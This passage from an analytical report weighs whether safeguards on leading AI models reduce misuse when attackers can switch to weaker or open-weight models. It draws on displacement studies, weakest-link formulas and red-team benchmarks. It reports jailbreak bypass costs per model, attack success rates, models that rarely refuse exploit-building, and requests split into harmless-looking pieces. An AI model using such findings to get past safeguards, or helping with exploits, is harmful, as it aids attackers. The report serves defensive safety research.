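This is the best-known evidence for displacement among determined planners, but it has some weaknesses. The counts show that one series fell as another rose, but not that the same people switched. The United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to prosecute or return hijackers, so the detectors probably weren't the only cause of the fall. There are also few studies to compare it with. For *Are Counter-Terrorism Strategies Effective?*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) went through more than 20,000 publications on terrorism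 and found seven that evaluated a measure with even moderate rigour, several of them by Enders or Sandler.

The same detectors also seem to have made many would-be hijackers give up. Hijackings in the United States dropped from 27 in 1972 to one in 1973, according to William Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking* (1978). Many American hijackers of that period wanted a ransom or a free trip to Cuba, and other kinds of hostage-taking were a poor substitute for someone who needed a plane. Political groups that wanted publicity or the release of prisoners had more alternatives.

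Mass-casualty attackers have switched weapons too. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s. Neither caused the mass deaths it wanted. The cult turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A chatbot's refusal seems very unlikely to have stopped this group. But one case isn't enough to estimate how often attackers switch, and plotters who gave up early seldom leave a record.

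### Burglars and thieves

There is much more evidence on ordinary crime, and it suggests that added protection displaces only part of it. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, street lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved to another place, time, target, method or type of offence. It had moved in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell where nobody had added protection, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. A common explanation is that offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime prevented was usually greater than the amount that moved to nearby areas.

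The 26% is the share of observations in which researchers detected any displacement, whether large or small, so it is not an estimate of d. The review does establish that complete displacement is uncommon. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reached a similar conclusion about policing in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*. When police concentrated on particular places, nearby areas were at least as likely to benefit as to suffer.

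These reviews rely heavily on studies of crime moving from one place to another, so they are an unreliable guide to AI misuse. A burglar who moves to a new district has to travel, learn the streets and risk standing out, while someone refused by one chatbot only has to open another. The reviews may also understate how often displacement happens, because evaluators can miss crime that moves far away or changes form.

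West Germany accidentally tested a closer parallel, a change of tool, when it introduced on-the-spot fines for motorcyclists without helmets in 1980. Anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse then stood out unless he had brought a helmet. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) found that motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose by only a few thousand. A small inconvenience stopped most of the thefts, even though cars and helmets were both easy to find. But most of these thieves probably wanted a ride home and could do without it.

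### How much displacement to expect

The terrorism studies and the crime reviews conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different kinds of people. An organised group with a fixed aim looks for a way around an obstacle, while an impulsive offender often does something else instead. Attackers who might use AI presumably include both kinds, so d is likely to be below 1 overall and close to 1 for the most capable attackers.

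That difference makes a simple headcount misleading. In an invented example, 90 of 100 attackers are casual, with a d of 0.2, and 10 are determined, with a d of 1, so 28 of the 100 move to the less-guarded model. If a determined attacker would get five times as much help from that model as a casual one, weighting attackers by that help raises d from 0.28 to 0.49. A's safeguards would then remove about half of the added risk, rather than the 72% calculated from the headcount.

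An attacker who switches models may still get caught because AI companies sometimes warn each other, as the threat reports show. After the blocked grant application led Anthropic to the chikungunya platform, the company passed its findings to other AI companies and to governments. In Kenya, Anthropic uncovered a network posting political messages after a tip from OpenAI that people it had dealt with before had returned. Someone planning a weapon may also face checks unrelated to AI, such as the screening of DNA orders. But a tip helps less if the attacker switches to a model on his own computer, and the chikungunya platform's quick return shows that a ban alone may achieve little.

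On current evidence, a company would be reckless to assume either that the attackers it refuses have no other option or that they all switch to one. Only the second assumption would justify lowering safeguards, and no study of AI users supports it.

### Data that could settle the matter

A company could use its own records to study what users do after a refusal. Filters usually give each request a score and block those above a threshold. Users whose requests score just above the threshold should closely resemble those just below it, except that they were refused. Comparing the two groups over the following month would show how many refused users rephrase, return under another name or stop asking. It would also provide the number of users refused, which the published cases lack.

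Following people to other companies is harder. Developers could compare scrambled versions of phone numbers or payment details, so that a match reveals a user they have in common without disclosing the others. They would need a comparison group too, because many people use several models anyway. If 40% of refused users turned up at a rival within a month, and so did 30% of similar users whose requests went through, the refusal would account for only about ten percentage points. Matching would miss people who use stolen keys or false identities. Resellers may also hide the prompts. The chikungunya platform, for example, sent its traffic through a service that kept no record of them.

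Another test is whether suspicious biology requests increase at other developers in the weeks after one developer tightens its biology filter on a known date. This requires no tracking of individuals, only weekly counts that several companies compile in the same way. It cannot detect a move to open-weight models that people run at home. The best evidence of that would probably come from arrested suspects' computers, which might show what they asked, where they were refused and which model they tried next.

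Even with full cooperation, there would be very few confirmed mass-casualty plotters. If investigators identified 20 whom a model had refused, and 10 of them had then switched to another model, the 95% confidence interval for d would run from about 0.27 to 0.73. Researchers could study larger groups, such as people who persistently seek dangerous biological information, but they would then have to argue that these people switch about as readily as plotters do.

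## What changes when models differ in how much they help an attacker?

The bird-flu researcher in Anthropic's threat report avoided the company's filters by using its weaker models, but got mostly clerical help from them. An attacker who switches to a less-guarded model can lose more from its lower ability than he gains from its looser safeguards. The weakest-link formula leaves out that loss because it uses the same value of h, the help a model would give without safeguards, for every model.

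Without that assumption, an attacker who can use any model still has a chance of success of

p₀ + max[h₁(1 − g₁), …, hₙ(1 − gₙ)]

but h no longer comes out of the brackets. The model with the largest residual help sets the risk, and can be called the binding model. It need not be the one with the weakest safeguards.

In a new example, Model A is the leading model, and without safeguards it would raise an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points. Model B has no safeguards and would raise it by 3 points. The table shows how much the attacker gains as the developer of Model A strengthens A's safeguards.

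| A's guard strength | Residual help from A | Residual help from B | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, A is much better guarded than B but still more dangerous. If A's guard strength is 0.7 or higher, removing all its safeguards would raise the attacker's gain from 3 points to 10, even though the attacker can already use an unguarded model.

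Let R stand for the largest residual help that the attacker can get from any other model. A's safeguards reduce his gain until A gives him no more than R, which happens at a guard strength of

g* = 1 − R / h_A

When R is 3 and h_A is 10, g* is 0.7. Strengthening A's safeguards from 0.7 to 0.99 doesn't reduce the help available to an attacker who switches freely, as long as B is unguarded. If B's developer withheld half of B's help, R would fall to 1.5 and g* would rise to 0.85. Strengthening A's safeguards from 0.7 to 0.85 would then reduce the help the attacker gets.

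Hirshleifer's island gives the same result if its ground is uneven. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) points out that uneven ground may make it worthwhile for one resident to build higher than the others. A resident in a hollow may need a three-metre dyke to match a neighbour who has built nothing on a rise. Water comes in where the top of the barrier is lowest, so it can come over a tall dyke that stands in a deep hollow. Model A is like the resident in the hollow because it could give an attacker more help.

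If B improves and its unguarded help rises to 6 points, g* falls to 0.4, and perfect safeguards on A remove 4 points of risk instead of 7. When B reaches 10, the two models are equally capable, g* is zero, and A's safeguards remove no risk. The weakest-link rule then applies in its strict form.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) associates the weakest-link rule with situations in which each individual has a veto on the total. B's developer starts with only a partial veto. If it leaves B unguarded, the attacker gains at least 3 points whatever everyone else does, but the developer can't raise the gain to 10. Its veto grows as B becomes more capable.

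### Safeguards as bought time

Less-guarded models tend to catch up, so safeguards on a leading model mostly delay attackers' access to its level of help. Suppose A's help stays at 10 percentage points, while B's is 3 in the first month and rises by one point a month until it reaches 10 in the eighth. If one attacker makes an attempt each month, perfect safeguards on A remove 7 points of risk in the first month, 6 in the second, and so on down to 1 in the seventh. The total is 28 points, or an expected 0.28 fewer successful attacks over the seven months.

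In this example, safeguards with a guard strength of only 0.5 would remove 25 of those 28 points if they were in place on the day of release, because B soon gives an attacker more help than A does with those safeguards. If A's developer instead added perfect safeguards three months after release, they would remove only 10.

The calculation assumes that attackers don't wait. A patient attacker could wait until the eighth month and then use B, in which case A's safeguards would only have delayed the attack. A delay may still save lives, because the attacker might lose interest or get arrested, and other people can use the months to prepare.

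Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She observes that training the best model costs more and more, while matching a fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster, she writes, can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Governments could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough soil. She therefore supports keeping new models private for months or years, but opposes trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation permanently.

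The protection a delay gives depends on the kind of attack. Restricted access to a leading model "can buy valuable time" for software defenders, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, because they can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same capability. In biology, a delay helps much less if nobody uses the time, because people don't become less vulnerable to a virus just because a would-be attacker has to wait.

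In hacking, open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, put the hacking gap at six to seven months in October 2026. In May, it had put the gap in general capability at four months. Astral Codex Ten's August blog essay, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, says closed models have led by about six months for several years and will probably continue to.

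The same lag in months can correspond to different values of R, though. A model six months behind the leader may give far less help when progress is rapid, and nearly as much when progress is slow. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results on hacking.

That makes the state of the buffer for biological weapons hard to judge. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement about its Deep Research system that its models were "on the cusp" of this ability. That system dates from early 2025, so open-weight models would have reached the same level by now if they lagged by less than a year in biology too.

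### Help that is useless below a threshold

In the monthly example, B's help grew smoothly, but some tasks may not work that way. If an attacker needs a model's help with one very difficult step, a model that can't quite do that step may be useless to him, however well it handles the rest.

Suppose B gives no useful help for seven months and crosses the threshold in the eighth. A's safeguards then remove the full 10 points in each of those seven months, for a total of 70 instead of 28. So a threshold makes safeguards on the leader more valuable until the other model crosses it, but then their value disappears all at once.

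Developers would also get less warning. B's scores on biology tests might rise steadily while its usefulness to an attacker stayed at zero, and then a small improvement could make it as dangerous as A. That improvement could come without a new release. Toner notes that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Such a technique could take every downloaded copy of B over the threshold at once.

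The threshold affects A's safeguards too. If an attacker needs usable answers to all of twenty questions and A's filters block five, the other fifteen may be worthless to him. In terms of help, A's guard strength is then 1, although its filters blocked only a quarter of the questions. If the filters instead block fifteen answers, but the attacker already knows those and needs only the other five, A's guard strength against him is zero, although its filters blocked three-quarters of the questions. The share of dangerous questions that a model refuses can therefore be much too high or too low as an estimate of g.

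### Safeguards that cost time or expose the attacker

A fixed guard strength treats safeguards as if they removed the same share of A's help for everybody. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues works differently. In their model, an attacker who makes Q requests a week would need r/Q weeks to make r requests to an unguarded assistant. Getting around the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) weeks. If p_pre(t) is his chance of success after t weeks with the unguarded assistant and p_post(t) is his chance with the guarded one, then

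p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The attacker gets the same help, but later. Clymer and colleagues average p_post over the amounts of time different attackers are willing to spend, which gives the average chance that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose attackers can also use B, which has no safeguards. Suppose too that ten weeks is enough to get all of either model's help when no safeguards are in place, and that every attacker will spend at least that long. A's safeguards add fifteen weeks, and an attacker who runs out of time before getting through them gets nothing from A. If one attacker in five will spend 25 weeks, those attackers gain 10 points from A and the rest gain 3 from B, for an average of 4.4. If A's developer increases the delay until only one attacker in twenty will spend the time needed, the average falls to 3.35.

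Here, longer delays keep reducing the average gain, with no cut-off at 0.7, as long as some attackers still think A is worth the trouble. The average can't fall below the 3 points that B offers.

Each attacker chooses the model that is best for him, so the developer has to find the largest residual help for each attacker first and average afterwards. Averaging first understates the risk. In the example, one attacker in five gets through A's guard, so A's average residual help is 2 points and a developer might report a guard strength of 0.8. The formula would then make B the binding model and give a gain of 3 points, when the true average is 4.4.

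Uncertainty about B has a similar effect. Suppose A's developer thinks B's help is equally likely to be 1 point or 5. The average is 3, which suggests a guard strength of 0.7. But the attacker then gains 3 points if B is weak and 5 if B is strong, or 4 on average. Raising A's guard strength to 0.9 lowers that average to 3. A developer that doesn't know how good the substitutes are should therefore guard its model more strongly than it would if it relied on its average estimate.

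Detection works differently again, because it can stop an attacker even after a model has helped him. Suppose A answers every question, but its developer's monitoring leads the police to a share c of attackers before they can strike. An attacker with a 2% chance of succeeding on his own would have a 12% chance with A if nobody stopped him, so his overall chance is (1 − c) × 12%. With B, which he runs at home, unmonitored, it is 5%. If he cares only about success, he prefers B once c exceeds 7/12, or about 58%. If he also fears prison, he switches at a lower c.

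Attackers who underestimate the monitoring stay with A, so better detection keeps reducing their chance of success. If c is 80%, an attacker using A succeeds 2.4% of the time, about half as often as he would with B. If c is 90%, he succeeds 1.2% of the time, less often than if he had never used AI, because his arrest also removes the chance he had on his own. Detection can therefore reduce the risk from these attackers below what it would be if they used B, which withholding help can't do because an attacker who can't get help from A turns to B.

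Clymer and colleagues convert account bans into time. When their testers do something that would have led to a ban, they keep their accounts, but the developer adds a penalty to the time they have spent. The size of the penalty is based on a separate team's attempts to get around the identity checks, and on expert judgement about illegal methods that testers can't use. This usefully puts very different safeguards on one scale, but an arrest can't be converted into time.

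### Attackers with different skills and budgets

Clymer and colleagues limit their safety case to novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. Other attackers would have different values of h and R for the same models, and so a different g*.

Suppose the figures of 10 and 3 points apply to a beginner, for whom g* is 0.7. A specialist may already know nearly everything B could provide, so that B adds only half a point while A adds 6. For him g* is about 0.92. Strengthening A's safeguards from 0.7 to 0.92 makes no difference to the beginner but removes most of what the specialist could still get from A. A different specialist might correct B's mistakes and fill in its gaps, and so get 5 points from B and 6 from A. For him g* is only about 0.17. A developer that has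 tested its model only on beginners can't tell which kind of specialist is more typical. This matters because specialists may also be able to do more damage.

The comparison also depends on price. AISI tested models on simulated attacks on computer networks and estimated that a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hacker with $1,000 could afford 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM or 840 with DeepSeek.

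A model often fails at the same point every time, and paying for more runs may not get it past that point. On one 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. If each run instead had an independent chance of working, the cheapest of the three models might be the most useful. For someone working on a pathogen, laboratory skill and materials probably matter more than the price of a run.

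Some attackers will want to run a model on their own machine to avoid monitoring. Many of the best open-weight models are too large for that, so these attackers have to wait for a smaller model that is equally good. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched leading models within a year or less. A's safeguards may therefore delay someone limited to a gaming computer longer than someone who can rent a server.

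### Rules between the sum and the minimum

Partial search, unequal access and differences among attackers all make the strict weakest-link rule less accurate. Economists have formulas for such intermediate cases. One describes what Arce and Sandler call a weaker-link good, for which the smallest contribution has the largest marginal effect, the next smallest has the next largest, and so on. In one of their numerical examples, two units of effort are worth 4 to each of two countries if each provides one unit, but only 3 if one country provides both. A single unit from one country is worth 2 even if the other does nothing, whereas it would be worth nothing under the weakest-link rule. Arce and Sandler think the strict weakest-link and best-shot rules are uncommon among global problems, and they give protection against computer viruses as an example of a weaker-link good.

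A short correction to Hirshleifer's original article contains a simple formula for the intermediate cases. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot: Correction*, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, x₁ to xₙ, and gives each rank a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights descend, so smaller contributions count for more. If every weight is 1, X is the sum. If w₁ is 1 and the rest are 0, X is the minimum. Putting all the weight on the largest contribution gives best-shot, though the weights then no longer descend. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and three developers who guard their models at 10, 60 and 90, X is 10 + 30 + 22.5 = 62.5. Guarding the least-guarded model ten points better would add 10 to X, while the same improvement would add 5 for the middle model and 2.5 for the best-guarded one.

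For AI misuse, the weights can come from how many models an attacker tries. Suppose there are three equally capable models, and each attacker tries some of them at random and keeps the most helpful one. The weight on a model's guard strength is then the chance that it is the least guarded of those the attacker tries.

| Models tried | Weight on least-guarded | Weight on middle | Weight on best-guarded |
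|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Trying two models gives a true descending-weight rule, between the average and the minimum.

Hirshleifer's formula, however, doesn't include h. It ranks contributions by size alone, so an unguarded toy model that can barely write a sentence would get the largest weight. Ranking models by residual help instead of guard strength, starting with the most helpful, fixes this. If A has a guard strength of 0.9, its residual help is 1 point and B's is 3, so an attacker who tries one of them at random gains 2 points on average. Perfect safeguards on A would reduce this to 1.5. Safeguards above g* therefore still protect, but only against people who don't search.

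Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a smoother rule that economists call CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each β is a positive weight on one contributor, and ρ controls how well one person's effort can replace another's. When ρ and every β equal 1, X is the sum of the contributions. X approaches the minimum as ρ falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as ρ rises towards infinity. Values of ρ below 1 describe weaker-link goods, and values above 1 describe better-shot goods, for which larger contributions count for more.

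For the three developers at 10, 60 and 90, setting each β to 1/3 keeps X on the same scale as the contributions.

| ρ | Total protection |
|---|---|
| towards −∞ (weakest-link) | 10 |
| −5 | 12.5 |
| −1 | 23.5 |
| 1 (average) | 53.3 |
| 5 | 74.1 |
| towards ∞ (best-shot) | 90 |

CES is convenient because a single number expresses how much the weakest contributor matters, but it gives the wrong result for unguarded models. When ρ is negative, one contribution of zero makes X zero, whatever the others contribute. A single unguarded model would therefore reduce protection to zero, even if it were useless to an attacker and had a tiny β. This is wrong for models A and B, where guarding A reduces the attacker's gain from 10 points to 3 even though B has no safeguards.

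Applying CES to residual help avoids this problem. Protection follows a weakest-link rule because the help an attacker gets follows a best-shot rule, so the CES formula with a very large ρ and every β equal to 1 gives his total help. A model with no residual help then adds nothing to the total.

Smaller values of ρ describe attackers who benefit from using several models together. At ρ = 1, the total help is the sum of the help from each model. In the earlier two-stage project, the attacker got 6 points from either model alone and 21 from both together, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.55.

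Both formulas describe a single moment, and they leave out the delay, the risk of arrest and the growth of B's abilities. Calculating each attacker's best option directly takes more work, but it shows the assumptions about attackers that a fitted ρ would hide.

### Is it pointless to guard a leading model once open-weight models exist?

Critics can fairly ask what safeguards on a leading model achieve if an attacker can download an open-weight model instead. In the notation above, their objection is right when R is at least as large as h_A. This requires that the open-weight model help with the attacker's particular task as much as A would without safeguards, that he be able to find and run it, and that A add nothing when he uses the two together. If these conditions hold for every attacker who matters, withholding A's help does not reduce the risk, though detection might still catch people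 who use A anyway.

Safeguards on a stronger model can still limit attackers when a weaker, unguarded model is available. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its general abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. GLM-5.2 therefore looks like model B, a less-guarded substitute some way behind the leader. Removing the safeguards from a stronger closed model could still have given attackers more help than GLM-5.2 did.

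Dismissing B because it is less capable would be the opposite mistake. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the precautions for an open-weight release on how capable it is compared with the leading closed models. Releases that exceed those models would get the most intensive testing, while releases well below them would need only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation.

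This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it compares B with A's full capability, and attackers only get what A's safeguards let through. If A has a guard strength of 0.9, attackers gain 1 point before B's release and 3 points afterwards, so B triples the help available to them despite being far less capable than A. A lagging open-weight model can therefore add more to the risk when the leading models have better safeguards.

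The choice of baseline can hide how much B adds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and notes that developers don't consistently say which they use. B adds 3 points compared with a world without AI, and 2 points compared with a world that has a well-guarded A. If the baseline treats A's unguarded abilities as already available, B appears to add nothing.

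Safeguards on A that are useless on their own may still be worth having together with safeguards on B. Suppose both models are hosted and would each give an attacker 10 points of help. If neither has safeguards, perfecting them on only one model achieves nothing, but perfecting them on both removes all 10 points. Each developer could therefore prove that its own safeguards are pointless, even though the two are jointly responsible for the entire risk. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to marginal-risk reasoning partly because it is "anti-cooperative" in this way. If B is open-weight, though, its developer can't restore protection by adding safeguards later, so the objection to guarding A becomes much stronger.

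By the time B catches up with A, A's developer has usually released a better model, so the same question arises for that one. Suppose successive leading models would give an attacker 3, 10, 15, 17 and 18 points of help, and the best unguarded substitute is always one generation behind. From the second model onwards, perfect safeguards on the leader reduce the help available to the attacker by 7, 5, 2 and then 1 point. The safeguards become less valuable, even though the lag stays the same, because each new model adds less help than the one before. Over the same period, the help available from the substitute rises from 3 points to 17.

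How long guarding the leading model remains worthwhile therefore depends partly on whether attackers eventually stop gaining from better models. Toner argues that they do when their goal is fixed, and she counts both engineering smallpox and hacking a power grid as fixed goals. Her argument is stronger for smallpox, because someone whose model can already guide him through every step has little use for a better one. But a power grid's operators can use new models to find and repair its weaknesses, so next year's attacker may need a more capable model than this year's. Toner accepts that defenders can stay ahead this way to some extent, but she doesn't think they can rely on it.

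## How far apart are today's models in safeguards and in help?

To find which model limits overall protection, we need to know how much each model could help with misuse without its safeguards, and how strong those safeguards are. Testers can only estimate both indirectly. They judge safeguards by measuring how hard it is to get forbidden answers out of a model. They sometimes judge help by watching people work with and without AI, but more often they test the model itself on hard problems in science or hacking.

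The evidence on models' safeguards is much better than the evidence on how much they help with misuse, because testers can attack a filter thousands of times without hurting anyone, but nobody can run a trial in which volunteers build a real weapon.

### The cost of getting past four leading models

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They also assembled 1,500 attacks, mostly from techniques that were already public. A computer combined 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

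Because running every attack on every request would have cost too much, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and continued only with attacks that worked at least half the time. An attack counted as a reliable bypass (a "universal jailbreak") if it eventually worked on three-quarters of all requests in a domain.

| Model | Reliable bypasses, 1,000 random attacks | Reliable bypasses, 500 chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
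|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost is the average amount someone with FAR.AI's software would spend to find one reliable bypass by random search. For Claude and GPT it is a statistical lower bound, because none of 1,000 random attacks was a reliable bypass, and that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a thousand.

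The models differed much less on plain requests. Timm and colleagues report that every model refused almost every chemical and explosives request made without a bypass. A test that counted only refusals of plain requests would have missed most of the difference between the models.

Choosing attacks by hand rather than at random raised the share that worked reliably from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the hand-picked attacks did best on the same combinations of model and domain as the random ones. An attacker's skill therefore seems to affect how easily attacks succeed much more than which of these models is easiest to attack.

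FAR.AI also tested the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no reliable bypass for either. At least with these attacks, an attacker would have gained nothing by switching to either company's older model.

### What the dollar figures leave out

The dollar figures measure search effort with one set of tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that they are not market prices. The novices in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues have up to $30,000, so they could afford even the $14,000 search, but few of them would have the software or know how to write it. The figures are more useful for ranking models than for estimating what a real attacker would spend.

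The gap could also be smaller for well-funded attackers. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which cost much more to run but can be particularly effective against the best-guarded models. They also scored answers in short conversations, so the results don't show whether a company's monitoring would catch an attacker during the weeks or months a real project takes.

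More importantly for the binding model, the test did not measure how much each model helps an attacker. The team got past the refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and listed the key content of its answers. An attack on another model counted as a success only if the answer included at least half of the harmful items on that list. So a successful attack on Grok shows that Grok gives much of what an attacker could already get from DeepSeek, but not that it gives more.

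The team itself had to switch to open-weight models to rate the draft requests, because closed models often refused.

Earlier research found that models give worse answers once somebody has got past their safeguards. Timm and colleagues point to newer work in which this loss of ability disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it for protection.

### No single weakest model

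Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four to get past overall, but not necessarily in biology. The tester's 500 attacks included ten reliable bypasses in biology for the earlier Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many reliable bypasses as Grok 4.3, or more. FAR.AI estimated that finding one in cyber would cost $24.

This makes the $58 figure easy to misread. In the technical report, an attack counts towards that figure if it is reliable in at least one of the five domains, so someone interested only in pathogens may get much less for $58 than a hacker would. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, however, describes the figure as the cost of an attack that drew out harmful information in every domain.

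The zero result in biology may be partly due to the grading, though, because the automated graders missed about a third of the real successes there. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all the biology requests would score only about 67%, short of the 75% needed to count. The same graders did credit ten attacks on Grok 4.3, so the improvement is probably real. But the test could have missed reliable biology bypasses for any of the models, including the two whose safeguards seemed to hold. In cyber, the graders missed only about a tenth of real successes, so those results are more trustworthy.

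### Models released since July

All four of those models are now behind the state of the art. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covers newer ones. It reports the chance that a single attack gets a model to help with a biological or chemical weapon. Three of its reports date from mid-November 2026.

| Model | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 1.4% |
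| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 5.7% |

In Gray Swan's biology test, attacks get past Gemini 4 Neon about twice as often as they get past GPT-6.2 Astra. FAR.AI found a much larger gap, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Gray Swan counts each successful attack, while FAR.AI looked for attacks that would work on nearly any request in a domain.

Repeated attempts narrow the gap further. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 25 would have a 52% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer from GPT-6.2 Astra and an 80% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. After 100 attempts, the chances would be 95% and almost 100%. These figures probably exaggerate how easy it is to get a forbidden answer, because some requests may never get through and the developer may close the account well before the hundredth attempt. A single forbidden answer may also be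 of little use to someone who needs dozens.

The range is wider when more developers are included. From 16 to 27 November, Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people tried to break 24 models. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, almost forty times as often.

The safeguards on a single model can also be uneven. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, including some without OpenAI's separate biology filters. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the filters rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, although a comparable version of the older GPT-6 Astra had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request on that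 test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would not have encountered the problem, but anyone who got around the filters could have.

Companies can also change safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts that experts had sorted by risk. Most models' behaviour hardly changed between 6 October and 5 November 2026, so a test at launch is usually a fair guide to a model's refusals for at least a few weeks.

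The exception was an Anthropic model that answered about 37% of the test's harmless biology questions before the change and 57% after it. Some of the apparent difference in skill between developers may come from how willing they are to refuse harmless questions from honest customers.

### Chinese and open-weight models

FAR.AI's four models were all closed. US government testers have compared American models with open-weight Chinese ones, most thoroughly in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai had published no results of its own on the model's safeguards or hacking ability. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it also published no safety framework for the model.

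CAISI gave 30 requests for help with cyberattacks to GLM-5.2, each with a clearly stated harmful purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public bypasses. When those bypasses did affect the answers, they often made them less detailed.

GLM-5.2 refused much less reliably when nobody stated a purpose. On ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw), it never refused, even over hundreds of steps. Attackers have no reason to state their purpose, and the Iranian malware developer in Anthropic's report had already found that harmless-looking pieces of the work got through more easily.

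GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI checked whether the models answered and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The results are therefore evidence about safeguards, but little evidence of how much the answers would help someone.

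A second assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), covers a more capable model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it open-weight by 27 July. The joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

All these results are for models with their refusal training intact. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers of an open-weight model can at best make its safeguards laborious to remove.

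### How much help people get

The most direct evidence of how much models help comes from trials that compare people who have AI with people who don't. These trials are few and small. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with unguarded models completed the core tasks 1.4 percentage points less often than novices without AI. But each group had about 76 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −9 to +6 points. The result is compatible both with AI having no effect on novices and with AI nearly doubling their success rate.

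The effect was clearer in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where models more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems. However, besides finding correct answers, an attacker has to get materials and make experiments work. A model's own test score can also overstate how well a beginner will do with it, since the novices usually did worse than the best model alone.

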